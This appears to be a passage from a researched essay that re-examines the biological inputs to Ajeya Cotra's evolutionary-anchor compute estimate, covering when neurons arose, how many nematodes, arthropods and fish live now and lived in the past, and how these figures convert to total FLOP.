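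*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) looked at which genes share a chromosome, instead of comparing the genes' sequences. If two chromosomes fuse in some lineage, their genes gradually mix, and later changes are very unlikely to separate them again. The team found sets of genes that are on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in the single-celled relatives of animals, but fused together in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians. This suggests that the fusions happened after comb jellies branched off.

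In *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, Copley (2025) objects that some of these gene sets may be chance groupings. The 2023 team estimated how often such groups arise by chance by shuffling the genes of each species independently. But related animals inherit similar arrangements, so this shuffling makes chance groupings look rarer than they are. Using a stricter test, Copley discarded three proposed fusions in the comparison with one single-celled relative and one in the comparison with another. The two fusions that passed in both comparisons show little mixing in the sponge, so they are the easiest to explain as fusions that later separated.

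A month earlier, Steenwyk and King (2025) had argued for sponges in *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, based on 785 tests on new and published data. Dunn and colleagues found errors in the analysis, and *Science* retracted the paper at its authors' request in February 2026. *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026) explains that the unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and that the software had mishandled another step. Dunn says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

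Other work still supports sponges. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes*, which compares which genes different animals have, gives a probability of 0.99 that sponges branched off first. But both sides of this dispute have repeatedly reported high statistical confidence, and the branching order remains unresolved.

### One origin or two

Comb jelly neurons are unusual enough to make a separate origin plausible. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used electron microscopy to map part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, in three dimensions. A single continuous membrane enclosed all five nerve-net neurons in the map, whereas most nervous systems consist of separate cells. The team found no synapses between the five neurons, but the net did have synapses with other cells, including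 those that drive the swimming hairs.

Nervous systems with different designs could still have evolved from a shared starting point. Burkhardt and colleagues leave the number of origins open, and they studied only an early life stage of one species. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* counts the fused net as support for a separate origin, but also considers the fusion a later specialisation, which would make it poor evidence about the first neurons. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes a net of 20 neurons in *Hydra*, a small freshwater cnidarian, where microscopists found no chemical synapses, so missing synapses are not unique to comb jellies.

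The chemistry of the cells gives conflicting evidence. Many neurons signal by releasing short protein fragments called neuropeptides. *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* reports that comb jelly cells make and release them with largely the same genes as cnidarians and bilaterians, and argues that these neurons share a common origin.

*Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* (Najle, Grau-Bové and colleagues, 2023) measured gene activity in more than 65,000 single cells from four kinds of placozoan. The researchers found fourteen types of peptide-secreting cell that use genes typical of neurons, including some for the sending side of a synapse. These cells have no synapses or long fibres, but they develop from precursor cells that resemble those of neurons. Sponges and comb jellies did not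 share this pattern of gene activity. Najle and colleagues conclude that much of the genetic equipment of cnidarian and bilaterian neurons evolved first in cells that signalled by secretion.

On that account, neurons emerged gradually, and comb jellies probably acquired theirs separately. But a lineage that had lost its neurons might still use some neuronal genes, so the placozoan cells don't rule out a single early origin.

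### The effect on the total

These disputes matter for biology but have little effect on the total. If neurons appeared with Eumetazoa instead of with the first animals, the starting date is about 20 million years later on the dates of Carlisle and colleagues and about 40 million years later on those of Lole Durbin and colleagues, a change of 3 to 6% of the whole period. The order of branching also has little effect on the 2024 dates. The estimated origin of animals is between 616 and 595 million years ago if comb jellies branched off first, and between 610 and 592 million years ago if sponges did.

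The table shows what happens to the total with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, at 10^25 FLOP/s for all animals.

| Start, millions of years ago | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 550 (slightly after *Auroralumina*) | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^41 |
| 600 (Cotra's source) | 1.9 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^41 |
| 750 (middle of the 2026 range) | 2.4 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^41 |
| 833 (oldest date in the 2015 study) | 2.6 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^41 |
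| 1,000 (Cotra's other figure) | 3.2 × 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^41 |

The total grows by a factor of only 1.8 from the first row to the last, even though the rows include both of the dates in Cotra's passage. Rounding has about as much effect, because the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's multiplication is 317 million years, which is shorter than any period in the table. Cotra's range for the number of nematodes has a much larger effect, changing the total by a factor of a hundred.

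A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the modern population of 10^21 animals has existed since the first neuron appeared. Animals wouldn't have become that numerous as soon as one lineage evolved neurons. Suppose neurons are 800 million years old, but for the first 200 million years the animals that had them did only a hundredth as much computing as today's. Those 200 million years would add only as much to the total as two million years at the modern rate. If animals became numerous only 400 million years ago, the effective time would be about 1.3 × 10^16 seconds, almost regardless of when the first neuron appeared.

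## How many small animals are alive today

Cotra's figure of 10^21 nematodes comes from *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*, a page on Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering. Tomasik calls his figures amateur estimates, and his range for nematodes is 10^20 to 10^22. In one of the calculations behind it, he multiplies about 10^14 square metres of biologically productive land by 10^5 to 10^8 nematodes per square metre, which gives 10^19 to 10^22 in soil, and then assumes that the sea has roughly as many. The top of his range also matches a figure from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which gives no source for it. Ecologists have since narrowed the range, at least for soil.

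### Worms in the soil

To estimate how many worms live in the world's soil, ecologists take small soil samples, separate out the worms (often by letting them swim or sink into water) and count them under a microscope. They then relate the counts to conditions that have been mapped worldwide, such as rainfall and soil acidity. They use that relationship to predict the density of worms in places nobody has sampled, and add up the predictions to get a world total.

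In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019), van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues estimated the abundance of soil nematodes worldwide using 6,759 samples from every continent. They used only the top 15 cm of soil so that the samples would be comparable. They averaged samples from the same square kilometre and excluded Antarctica, where the maps had too many gaps, which left 1,876 locations.

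The median count was 2,329 worms per 100 g of dry soil in tundra and 2,159 in northern conifer forest, but only 81 in hot deserts. Cold, wet soils hold many worms because dead plants decay slowly there, and the organic matter that builds up feeds the microbes that many nematodes eat.

The team then combined the counts with 73 maps of climate, soil, vegetation and other conditions, and tried 405 versions of a statistical model. The best was a random forest, which sorts locations by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the soil is more acidic than a certain level, repeats this with many different sets of questions, and averages the resulting estimates. It estimated the number of nematodes in every square kilometre of land outside Antarctica. These add up to (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10^20 nematodes, which together weigh about 300 million tonnes, or 0.7 micrograms each.

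A rough calculation gives a result close to the published total. If dry soil weighs 1.2 tonnes per cubic metre, a slab one metre square and 15 cm deep weighs about 180 kg. At 2,000 worms per 100 g, it holds 3.6 million worms. The published total averages 3.3 million per square metre of land outside Antarctica.

### What the error bar leaves out

An error of 15% is surprisingly small for a model that is not very good at predicting individual places. When van den Hoogen and colleagues held back a tenth of the locations at a time and predicted them from the rest, the model explained 43% of the variation, compared with 86% on the data used to fit it. It also tended to overestimate the number of worms where there were few and underestimate it where there were many. Such errors partly cancel in the global total, so the total can be much more accurate than the estimate for any one place.

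Errors in individual samples don't cancel out if every sample misses worms for the same reason. In some samples, extraction recovers less than half of the nematodes. The census also leaves out nematodes deeper than 15 cm and those in the layer of dead leaves on top of the soil, where they can be very numerous in tropical forests. The ±0.64 describes the spread of the model's predictions and doesn't account for any of these missed worms.

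Most of these omissions make the total too low. If the extraction missed half of the worms everywhere, the number in the top 15 cm would be 8.8 × 10^20. If there were as many worms below that depth as above it, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^21. Both assumptions are probably too generous, since recovery was low only in some samples and most soil life is near the surface.

Researchers tend to study an animal where it is common, which may also bias the estimate upward. The random forest should correct for some of this, because it can predict low densities for poor soils that few people visit, but it had little training data from the Sahara and the Arabian Desert.

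An older estimate suggests how much the result depends on the choice of sites. Georgia Ray's *How many neurons are there?* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2018), commissioned by Paul Christiano, used a study of twelve sites with an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of soil in the top 10 cm. Ray doubled the count to allow for deeper soil and got 3 × 10^20. Without the doubling, the same density down to 15 cm would give about 2.2 × 10^20, half of the later census, which is a fairly small difference for a study with so few sites.

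### Worms on the seabed

The ocean covers more than twice as much of the Earth as land does, so its floor could hold most of the world's nematodes. Older studies estimated several million nematodes under each square metre of both soil and seabed. Reducing Suffering cites a calculation from these densities that gives 2.5 × 10^21 nematodes for the whole planet, most of them in the sea.

But the deep seabed gets very little food, and animals become scarcer with depth. A 2006 survey by Rex and colleagues recorded this decline across 128 studies. Ray multiplied the survey's densities by the area of seabed at each depth, as Eukaryote Writes Blog describes, and got 9 × 10^19 tiny animals, mostly nematodes. That is about 250,000 per square metre, roughly a twentieth of the older figure. Ray gives no error range for the seabed. A factor of three either way is a guess, but the error would have to be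 much larger for the seabed to hold more animals than the soil.

Soil and seabed together have about 5.3 × 10^20 nematodes, half of Cotra's 10^21. This estimate leaves out deeper soil, and extraction misses some nematodes, so the true number could easily be 10^21 or a little more. Cotra's figure is therefore about right, and certainly accurate enough for a calculation that rounds everything to a power of ten. The lower end of Cotra's range, 10^20, is less than a quarter of the soil census estimate for the top 15 cm alone.

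The upper end is very hard to defend. For the top 15 cm of the world's soil to hold 10^22 nematodes, the average square metre of land would need about 75 million of them, or around 40,000 per 100 g of soil. The scale on the map by van den Hoogen and colleagues stops at 19,000. Even if half of the nematodes lived deeper or in the sea, the average soil would have to be as densely populated as the richest square kilometre on the map.

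The census also doesn't measure how many of these worms are active at a given moment. Nearly 39% of them live in tundra and northern forests, where the ground is frozen for much of the year. If the worms there were active for only half the year, the average number active at any moment would be about 19% lower. Cotra's formula doesn't adjust for this, but the correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

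### Mites, springtails and ants

Soil also contains huge numbers of arthropods. Most are mites, which are relatives of spiders, or springtails, wingless animals a few millimetres long or less that zoologists used to classify as insects. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) collected about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They divided the land into broad types, such as tropical forest and cropland, rather than modelling every square kilometre, and multiplied the average density in each type by its area. The averages ranged from about 200,000 animals per square metre in northern forests to 1,000 in deserts.

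Their total is 10^19 soil arthropods, with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^19. They got the range by adding up the low ends of the estimates for every group and land type, then the high ends. This assumes that all the errors go in the same direction, so the range is deliberately wider than chance alone would produce. It still can't fully allow for biases in the data. Most samples come from rich countries, and people prefer to sample in seasons when arthropods are plentiful. Arthropods above ground are larger and much less numerous, so they add little to the count.

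Ants need separate methods because most live in scattered colonies that a soil core will usually miss. Earlier estimates assumed that ants were 1% or 10% of all insects. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, trace many of these estimates to a single 1960 figure for insects, and note that the first published estimate, 10^15 ants, appeared in a children's book.

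In 2022, Schultheiss and colleagues replaced these guesses with an estimate of 2 × 10^16 ants, based on counts from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter and corrected for workers that stay in the nest and for ants in trees. Fayle and Klimes think this is almost certainly too low. Researchers usually count ants in trees by spraying insecticide fog from the ground and collecting what falls. At one site this gave 40 ants per square metre, but fogging every layer of the canopy gave 806. Another study, which included the soil as well as the litter, found around 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forest, compared with Schultheiss and colleagues' 28 to 58. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate 5 × 10^16 ants, with a range of 1 to 9 × 10^16, excluding ants in trees. Ants are only about half a percent of the arthropods in soil.

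### Where the 10^19 insects came from

The total for soil arthropods is the same as the 10^19 "insects" that Shulman and Bostrom used in 2012, a number they took from the entomologist Curtis Sabrosky's chapter in the US Department of Agriculture's 1952 yearbook, *Insects*. The number has held up very well, but most soil arthropods aren't insects.

In a post for Eukaryote Writes Blog, Ray looked into the sources behind this figure. The yearbook describes counts from the top 12 inches of English fields. In most counts, mites and springtails made up at least two-thirds of the animals, and in some, springtails alone were nine-tenths of the "insects". In two other studies, all other insects came to less than 5%. In a passage that Tomasik quotes in Reducing Suffering's *Abundances of Soil Organisms*, Sabrosky warns that mites and springtails are so numerous that a slight change in technique could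 change the count by millions per acre.

At Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, the count rose from 20 million insects per acre to between 200 and 400 million as extraction methods improved, according to a 1960 paper by the entomologist C. B. Williams that Reducing Suffering quotes. The higher counts are 5 to 10 animals per square centimetre, and Williams multiplied them by the world's land area to get 8 × 10^18. He thought this might be too high, because so much land is cold and barren, and settled on 10^18 as a working figure. Tomasik suspects that this paper is the source of most of the insect totals found online, but Shulman and Bostrom's number can't have come from it, since Sabrosky's chapter is eight years older.

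Shulman and Bostrom got their 10^24 neurons by giving every one of these animals a fruit fly's brain. Ray assumed instead that 1 to 5% of them were larger arthropods that could reasonably have as many neurons as a fruit fly, and treated the rest as springtails. Nobody had counted a springtail's neurons, so Ray used Tomasik's guess of 5,800, which comes from comparing its body size with a fruit fly's. The sum for the 1% case is

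10^17 larger arthropods × 10^5 neurons + 9.9 × 10^18 small ones × 5,800 neurons ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 neurons

If larger arthropods make up 5% of the total, the result is about 10^23. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is therefore 10 to 15 times too high for arthropods on land. The survey by Rosenberg and colleagues supports the lower figures, because more than 95% of its soil arthropods are mites and springtails.

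How much this correction changes their total depends on what they meant by the factor of ten that they added for all other animals. If they meant that those animals always have nine times as many neurons as land arthropods, the total shrinks in proportion to the arthropod number, and their figure for the simple model of a neuron falls from 3 × 10^44 FLOP to between 2 and 3 × 10^43. If they had a fixed number of neurons in mind for the other animals, the correction removes less than a tenth of the total. Either reading is possible, since they gave no calculation for the factor.

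### Copepods and fish

Counts in the open ocean are much less certain. Copepods, mostly a millimetre or two long, dominate the animal plankton, and biologists usually catch them in nets that small ones can slip through. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog, samples from different depths suggest about 1.2 × 10^18 copepods and similar animals, but nets with a 0.2 mm mesh catch only 7% of the plankton in this size class. Dividing by 7% gives 1.6 × 10^19. The blog's corrected figure is 8 × 10^18, about half of that, and the blog doesn't explain the difference.

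Other estimates are higher still. Reducing Suffering reproduces a table from a 2018 census of life on Earth by the biologists Bar-On, Phillips and Milo. The table, rounded to the nearest power of ten, lists 10^21 nematodes, the same as Cotra's figure, and 10^20 marine arthropods. One website gives a figure of more than 10^21 copepods, which assumes one in every litre of seawater, but Tomasik doubts that assumption because there are probably very few in the deep ocean.

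Tomasik's page also covers gastrotrichs and rotifers. Gastrotrichs are microscopic worm-like animals that live mainly among grains of sediment. At 50,000 per square metre, which is near the low end of published counts, the seabed would have 1.8 × 10^19 of them, though a survey of all small seabed animals would already include these. Rotifers, which live in fresh water and damp soil, may be about as numerous as land arthropods, but Tomasik puts two question marks after that guess.

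Researchers have a better idea of the total weight of fish than of their number. A survey that used sound instead of nets put the fish in the world's oceans at about 10 billion tonnes. The number depends on their average weight. In Ray's estimate for Eukaryote Writes Blog, the species that people catch average about 56 g. If all fish weighed that much, there would be about 2 × 10^14. But many fish in the ocean's dim middle depths are bristlemouths, which are about 4 cm long and weigh about a third of a gram. If all fish except the species people catch were that small, there would be nearly 3 × 10^16. The census by Bar-On and colleagues gives 10^15 fish, which is between the two.

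Land vertebrates are far less numerous. Reducing Suffering cites a 1997 estimate of 200 to 400 billion birds and a later one of 87 billion breeding birds. The upper figure for wild mammals, nearly 10^12, comes from multiplying the number of birds by 2.25, the ratio of mammals to birds in Britain. Venkateshan K, a critic of the page, argued in 2019 that such figures are too high because ecologists study places where animals are common, and suggested 25 billion mammals instead.

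Even if the sea has 10^20 arthropods, about four in five animals are still nematodes, and with the lower estimates for copepods, more than nine in ten are. In the table below, the ranges for nematodes and copepods are rough judgements based on the methods described above. The other ranges come from published ranges or the alternative estimates already given.

| Animals | Alive at one time | Range | Method |
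|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 | Soil samples and a model based on global maps |
| Seabed nematodes and similar animals | 9 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 | Density at each depth × area of seabed |
| Copepods and similar plankton | 10^19 | 10^18 to 10^20 | Net samples, corrected for small animals |
| Soil mites and springtails | 10^19 | 0.5 to 2 × 10^19 | Average density × area of each land type |
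| Rotifers | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^19 or more | Guess from local densities |
| Other soil arthropods, including ants | under 5 × 10^17 | up to 10^18 | Remainder of the soil arthropod count |
| Ants alone | 5 × 10^16 | 1 to 9 × 10^16 | Litter and soil samples |
| Fish | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^16 | Total weight ÷ typical weight |
| Wild mammals | 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^10 to 10^12 | Ratio to birds, and local densities |
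| Birds | 10^11 | 4 × 10^10 to 4 × 10^11 | Local densities × area |
| People | 8 × 10^9 | | National censuses |

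## Animal numbers in the distant past

Cotra's total assumes that nematodes were about as numerous on average in the past as they are now, but the passage quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* gives no evidence for this. We can't count ancient nematodes, but we can ask whether they had habitat and food. More than four-fifths of the nematodes in the present-day estimates live in soil, and for much of early animal history there was very little soil of the modern kind.

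### Land before plants

Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth today. According to McMahon and Parnell's *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass*, they appeared on land about 470 million years ago and probably came to dominate global biomass only 380 to 300 million years ago. Before plants appeared, the land had only mats and crusts of microbes. The table gives the paper's estimates of the carbon in living things, in billions of tonnes.

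| | Before land plants | With land plants, before human clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Land plants | 0 | 980 |
| Soil microbes and fungi | 0.5–5 | 15 |
| Life in water | 1.5–3.5 | 3–8.5 |

The soil figure comes from a comparison with deserts. Tropical forest soils typically contain only about 4.5 times as much microbial matter as the same volume of desert soil, so if all land were desert, its soils would still contain about 5 billion tonnes. McMahon and Parnell extended the range down to 0.5 billion tonnes because even desert microbes cluster around plants.

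Many nematodes eat microbes, so a first guess is that soils without plants could have supported between a thirtieth and a third as many nematodes as today's soils. An estimate based on the modern soil census is similar. If all land had held as few nematodes as hot deserts do now, at 81 per 100 g of soil, the top 15 cm would have contained about 2 × 10^19, roughly a twentieth of the present number.

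There may have been no nematodes on land at first. The oldest certain nematodes, found in the 400-million-year-old Rhynie Chert, lived in the air chambers of an early land plant. *Signatures of adaptation to plant parasitism in nematode genomes* calls the group's earlier history speculative because so few fossils exist. *Evolution of Animal Parasitism in Nematodes of the Suborder Spirurina* describes the usual view, that nematodes began in the sea and were living in soil by the early Devonian, just over 400 million years ago. It also considers a move to land in the Cambrian, more than 485 million years ago, but the evidence for such an early date comes mainly from molecular clocks.

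Some geologists think the early land was less barren than this. Planavsky (2021) argues that microbes on land captured a significant amount of carbon even before plants existed. This is compatible with the table, because a microbial mat can grow quickly while containing little living matter at any moment. But Edwards concludes that the ground cover of the Ordovician and Silurian, the two periods before the Devonian, was very probably less productive than modern vegetation.

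### Mites, springtails and insects

Soil arthropods probably became common at about the same time as soil nematodes. Molecular clocks give a range of dates for their arrival on land. *A Cambrian–Ordovician Terrestrialization of Arachnids* (Lozano-Fernandez, Tanner and colleagues, 2020) dates the origin of arachnids, which include mites, to the Cambrian or Ordovician. *A molecular palaeobiological exploration of arthropod terrestrialization* favours the Ordovician or Silurian for arachnids and the Ordovician for the group that includes insects and springtails. *Was There a Cambrian Explosion on Land?* (Tihelka, Howard and colleagues, 2022) points out that fossils of complex land ecosystems with both plants and animals appear only in the Silurian and Devonian.

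To work out what the first soil communities were like, Schaefer and Caruso (2019) built a family tree of 112 living species of oribatid mites, one of the most common groups of soil animals. They dated the tree with fossils and mapped the mites' body size, shape and diet onto it. Different sizes and shapes, which suit different spaces between soil particles, had evolved by the Devonian and Carboniferous. Schaefer and Caruso conclude that the soil food web was already as structured in the Devonian as it is today. But a food web can have all its modern roles and still have few animals per square metre, and the fossils can't show how many there were. The Rhynie Chert, which also preserved the early nematode, has yielded only five mite specimens from the wider group that includes oribatids, and one springtail.

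Georgia Ray's study for Eukaryote Writes Blog cites a 2014 genetic analysis by Misof and colleagues that dates the first insects to about 470 million years ago and links their diversification to flight, about 324 million years ago. Diversification means more species, not necessarily more animals, and most soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which don't fly. Flight matters more for the number of neurons, because flying insects tend to have larger brains. If all the larger arthropods in Ray's 5% case, with their 5 × 10^22 neurons, had arrived 324 million years ago instead of 470 million, there would have been about 7 × 10^30 fewer neuron-years, or 7% of Ray's lowest total for all of history.

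### The sea

Animals lived in the sea long before they lived on land, but the sea probably held fewer of them than it does today. In water, consumers now outweigh organisms that make their own food by two to one, but McMahon and Parnell think consumers were much scarcer before the oceans gained more oxygen. Land plants may have contributed to that change. Lenton calculates that the earliest plants raised the oxygen in the air to its present level by 400 million years ago.

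For *Macroevolutionary coupling of marine biomass and biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* (2025), Pulkit Singh and colleagues at Stanford looked for direct evidence in limestone, compiling data on 7,749 samples from the last 541 million years. Geologists had cut each sample thin enough for light to pass through and measured under a microscope how much of it was made of shells from animals, algae and single-celled organisms. According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *New study shows how biomass changed over 500 million years*, shells made up on average less than 10% of the rock in the Cambrian, well over 20% for much of the next 230 million years, and more than 40% in the last 66 million. The rise was similar in shallow and deep water and at different latitudes.

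If nematodes on the seabed followed the same trend, there were at most a quarter as many in the Cambrian as there are now. This is only a guess, because nematodes have no shells. *The influence of the biological pump on ocean chemistry* cites studies of snails, clams and brachiopods that suggest animal metabolism rose more than tenfold over the same period. Worms might have benefited from the extra food this implies, or bigger animals might have taken some of it.

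### Could there have been more animals than today?

This evidence suggests that early animal numbers were lower than today's, but later numbers could have been higher. People have cleared much forest, and the pre-human figure of 980 billion tonnes of carbon in plants is nearly twice the usual estimates for the present. Gurung (2022) modelled vegetation through time and found that the geography and rainfall of the Jurassic to Paleogene (roughly 200 to 23 million years ago) could have supported more plants than other periods. McMahon and Parnell doubt that plant biomass ever went far above the pre-human level, because more oxygen in the air would have caused more fires.

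More plants wouldn't necessarily mean more nematodes. Nearly 39% of today's soil nematodes live in tundra and northern forests, and such cold soils were scarce during the warmest periods. If nothing had replaced those nematodes, soils would have held nearly 39% fewer than today.

The food supply sets a rough upper limit on animal numbers. Crockford's *How much life has ever existed on Earth?* describes a 2023 study of primary production, the carbon that plants, algae and microbes turn into living matter. One of the study's methods uses oxygen isotopes in sulfate from ancient salt deposits, which record how productive the biosphere was when the salt formed. The study estimates that living things have processed about 10^20 tonnes of carbon since life began and now process 2 × 10^11 tonnes a year. Processing the total at today's rate would take only 500 million years, although life is at least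 3.8 billion years old.

Productivity must therefore have been much lower for most of that time. It also can't have been far above today's level since the Cambrian began, because 540 million years at twice the present rate would come to more than double the total for all of history. Both numbers are rounded, so productivity could still have been modestly higher than it is today. Crockford adds that land plants, despite arriving late, have probably contributed more than any other group, though cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) may have contributed more.

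### Why mass extinctions hardly matter

About 250 million years ago, the end-Permian extinction killed some 96% of marine species, and the shell content of limestone fell to about 3%, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability. A loss of species need not mean an equal loss of individuals, because the survivors can multiply. Schaefer and Caruso found no sign of this extinction in the rate at which the mites' family tree branched, but that rate doesn't measure the number of mites.

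Even if numbers did collapse, the effect on the total would be small. Suppose the extinction cut the number of animals to a tenth for ten million years. The loss would equal nine million years of activity at the normal level, or 1.5% of a 600-million-year history. Palaeontologists usually count five great mass extinctions, and five such collapses would remove 7.5%. If all animals had disappeared for ten million years each time, the loss would be about 8%. Halving the total would take about 300 million years with almost no animals.

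### A population that rises in steps

A slow early rise in animal numbers affects the total more than a brief collapse does. To estimate the effect, we can replace the constant population with one that rises in steps from 600 million years ago. We keep Cotra's 10^21 animals at 10^4 FLOP/s each as the modern level. The shares of that level below are guesses that roughly follow the evidence. The 10% for the Cambrian and early Ordovician is close to what we get by combining half of today's seabed nematodes with land as sparsely populated as a desert.

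| Millions of years ago | Length (million years) | Share of modern number | Equivalent at modern level (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–540 | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 540–470 | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| 470–380 | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| 380–0 | 380 | 100% | 380 |
| Total | 600 | | 414.6 |

Within each step the population is constant, so the integral is just the sum of each population multiplied by its length of time:

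∫ N(t) dt = 10^21 × 414.6 million years ≈ 4.1 × 10^29 animal-years

The total is 1.3 × 10^37 animal-seconds, or 1.3 × 10^41 FLOP at 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. A constant population over the same 600 million years would give 1.9 × 10^41 FLOP, so the steps lower the estimate by less than a third.

The last step contributes more than nine-tenths of the result, so the early shares hardly matter. The total is more sensitive to the assumption that animal numbers reached the modern level 380 million years ago. If there were only a quarter as many animals as today until 100 million years ago, the equivalent time falls to about 205 million years and the total to 6.5 × 10^40 FLOP, a third of the constant-population estimate. For the total to be a tenth of the constant-population estimate, the equivalent time would have to be only 60 million years. That would require almost no animals to have existed until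 after the extinction of the dinosaurs, when their numbers would have risen to today's level.

### Ray's count of neurons

Ray's study takes a different approach. Ray estimated how many neurons are alive now, then how many neuron-years there have been. For each group of animals, Ray chose a representative species and multiplied its neurons by the number of animals. The abstract gives 10^23 to 10^24 neurons for the whole planet, but the more detailed figures in the summary and the body of the study don't agree with each other:

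| Neurons alive now | Summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 1.17–7.70 × 10^23 | 2.23 × 10^23 to 2.73 × 10^24 |
| Land arthropods | 1–2 × 10^23 | 0.6–2 × 10^23 |
| Fish | 0.42–1.4 × 10^23 | 0.42–1.45 × 10^23 |
| Total | 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 | 1–3 × 10^24 |

Both the 2017 PDF on Eukaryote Writes Blog and the web page that Ray updated in March 2018 contain this mismatch. Most of it comes from the nematodes, and the summary's figures fit Ray's animal counts better. Ray estimated 3.9 × 10^20 nematodes in soil and on the seabed, which at 302 neurons each gives 1.17 × 10^23 neurons. The summary's upper figure of 7.7 × 10^23 neurons comes from an older, higher density of five million nematodes per square metre over the whole surface of the planet.

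The same density over land alone gives 2.23 × 10^23, the lower estimate in the body of the study. The study's upper estimate, 2.73 × 10^24, is probably an error in the exponent, because it is a hundred times the number of neurons implied by Ray's seabed count.

### Ray's high and low bounds

For the history, Ray estimates 1 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, with an uncertainty of about an order of magnitude.

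The low bound multiplies 2.29 × 10^23 neurons by the 470 million years since insects evolved, giving about 1.08 × 10^32 neuron-years. Ray chose this date because insects seemed to account for much of the total. Other animals might have filled the same role earlier, but Ray thinks this is unlikely, since insects colonised the land at about the same time as plants. Ray hoped that leaving out earlier animals would roughly cancel the error of assuming modern insect numbers from the start. The date also works for nematodes, because the first land plants appeared around then, but it isn't a strict lower bound, since soils took tens of millions of years more to develop.

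For the high bound of 6.84 × 10^32, Ray assumed that the number of neurons had stayed proportional to the mass of multicellular life since the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, when many animal groups appeared within a short time. Ray read the biomass off a graph in steps of 100 million years and added up the results. The graph comes from *Causes and timing of future biosphere extinctions* (Franck, Bounama and von Bloh, 2006), which modelled how carbon moves between the Earth's interior, the oceans, the air and living things.

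In this model, growth depends on temperature and carbon dioxide. Multicellular life increases explosively at the start of the Cambrian, then declines slowly as carbon dioxide falls. It even drops slightly about 350 million years ago, when vascular plants spread. McMahon and Parnell describe nearly the opposite, with plants growing from nothing to dominate the living world by about that time. The model wasn't designed to track animals, and most of its multicellular life today would be plants.

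Ray was sceptical of the graph at first because it shows about as much carbon in bacteria and similar cells as in multicellular life. A 1998 study by Whitman and colleagues persuaded Ray that this was plausible. But that study placed much of the microbial carbon in sediment under the seafloor, and McMahon and Parnell report that later measurements lowered the estimate for that sediment from 303 billion tonnes to about 4 billion.

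The shape of the graph makes little difference to the high bound. Spread over 540 million years, 6.84 × 10^32 neuron-years is an average of 1.3 × 10^24 neurons, only about 15% more than the sum of the upper figures in Ray's summary. The high bound exceeds the low bound mainly because it starts from nearly five times as many living neurons. Most of the extra neurons belong to nematodes, and later soil counts and the seabed survey don't support such large numbers.

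The present estimate of 5.3 × 10^20 nematodes, combined with Ray's figures for arthropods and fish, implies that about 2.6 to 5 × 10^23 neurons are alive now. Multiplying this by the 415 million years from the step calculation gives 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^32 neuron-years, which is near Ray's low bound.

### Vertebrates

Ray made a separate estimate for vertebrates, most of whose neurons belong to fish. Ray started the count 360 million years ago, when many kinds of predatory fish appeared, reasoning that these predators needed plenty of fish to eat. The first fish lived about 500 million years ago, but they were simple and probably had small brains. Modern fish together have 0.42 to 1.45 × 10^23 neurons, so the total over those 360 million years is about 1.5 to 5.2 × 10^31 neuron-years. Ray made no correction for modern fishing, because most fish are small species that live too deep for people to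 catch.

Land vertebrates add a few per cent at most. All the humans who have ever lived, about 107 billion by Ray's figure, add around 3 × 10^23 neuron-years if they lived for 30 years on average. Ray's text gives a number about a tenth as large, but the difference is too small to matter. The study's final range is 1.50 to 5.25 × 10^31 for all vertebrates and 1.59 to 5.15 × 10^31 for fish alone. The lower ends can't both be right, since fish are vertebrates, but they differ by only 6%.

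### From neuron-years to FLOP

To convert neuron-years to FLOP, we multiply by the seconds in a year and then by a rate for each neuron. Near Ray's low bound, the first step is

10^32 neuron-years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 3 × 10^39 neuron-seconds

At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate that Cotra's figure for a nematode implies, this is about 10^41 FLOP. At 1,000 FLOP/s, Shulman and Bostrom's rate for an extremely simple model of a neuron, it is about 3 × 10^42. The table gives the totals at both rates for the other estimates.

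| Estimate | Neuron-years | FLOP at 33 FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, low bound | 1.1 × 10^32 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 3.4 × 10^42 |
| Ray, high bound | 6.8 × 10^32 | 7 × 10^41 | 2.2 × 10^43 |
| Ray, vertebrates only | 1.5–5.25 × 10^31 | 1.6–5.5 × 10^40 | 0.5–1.7 × 10^42 |
| Cotra's inputs | 10^32 | 10^41 | 3 × 10^42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 10^34 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^44 |

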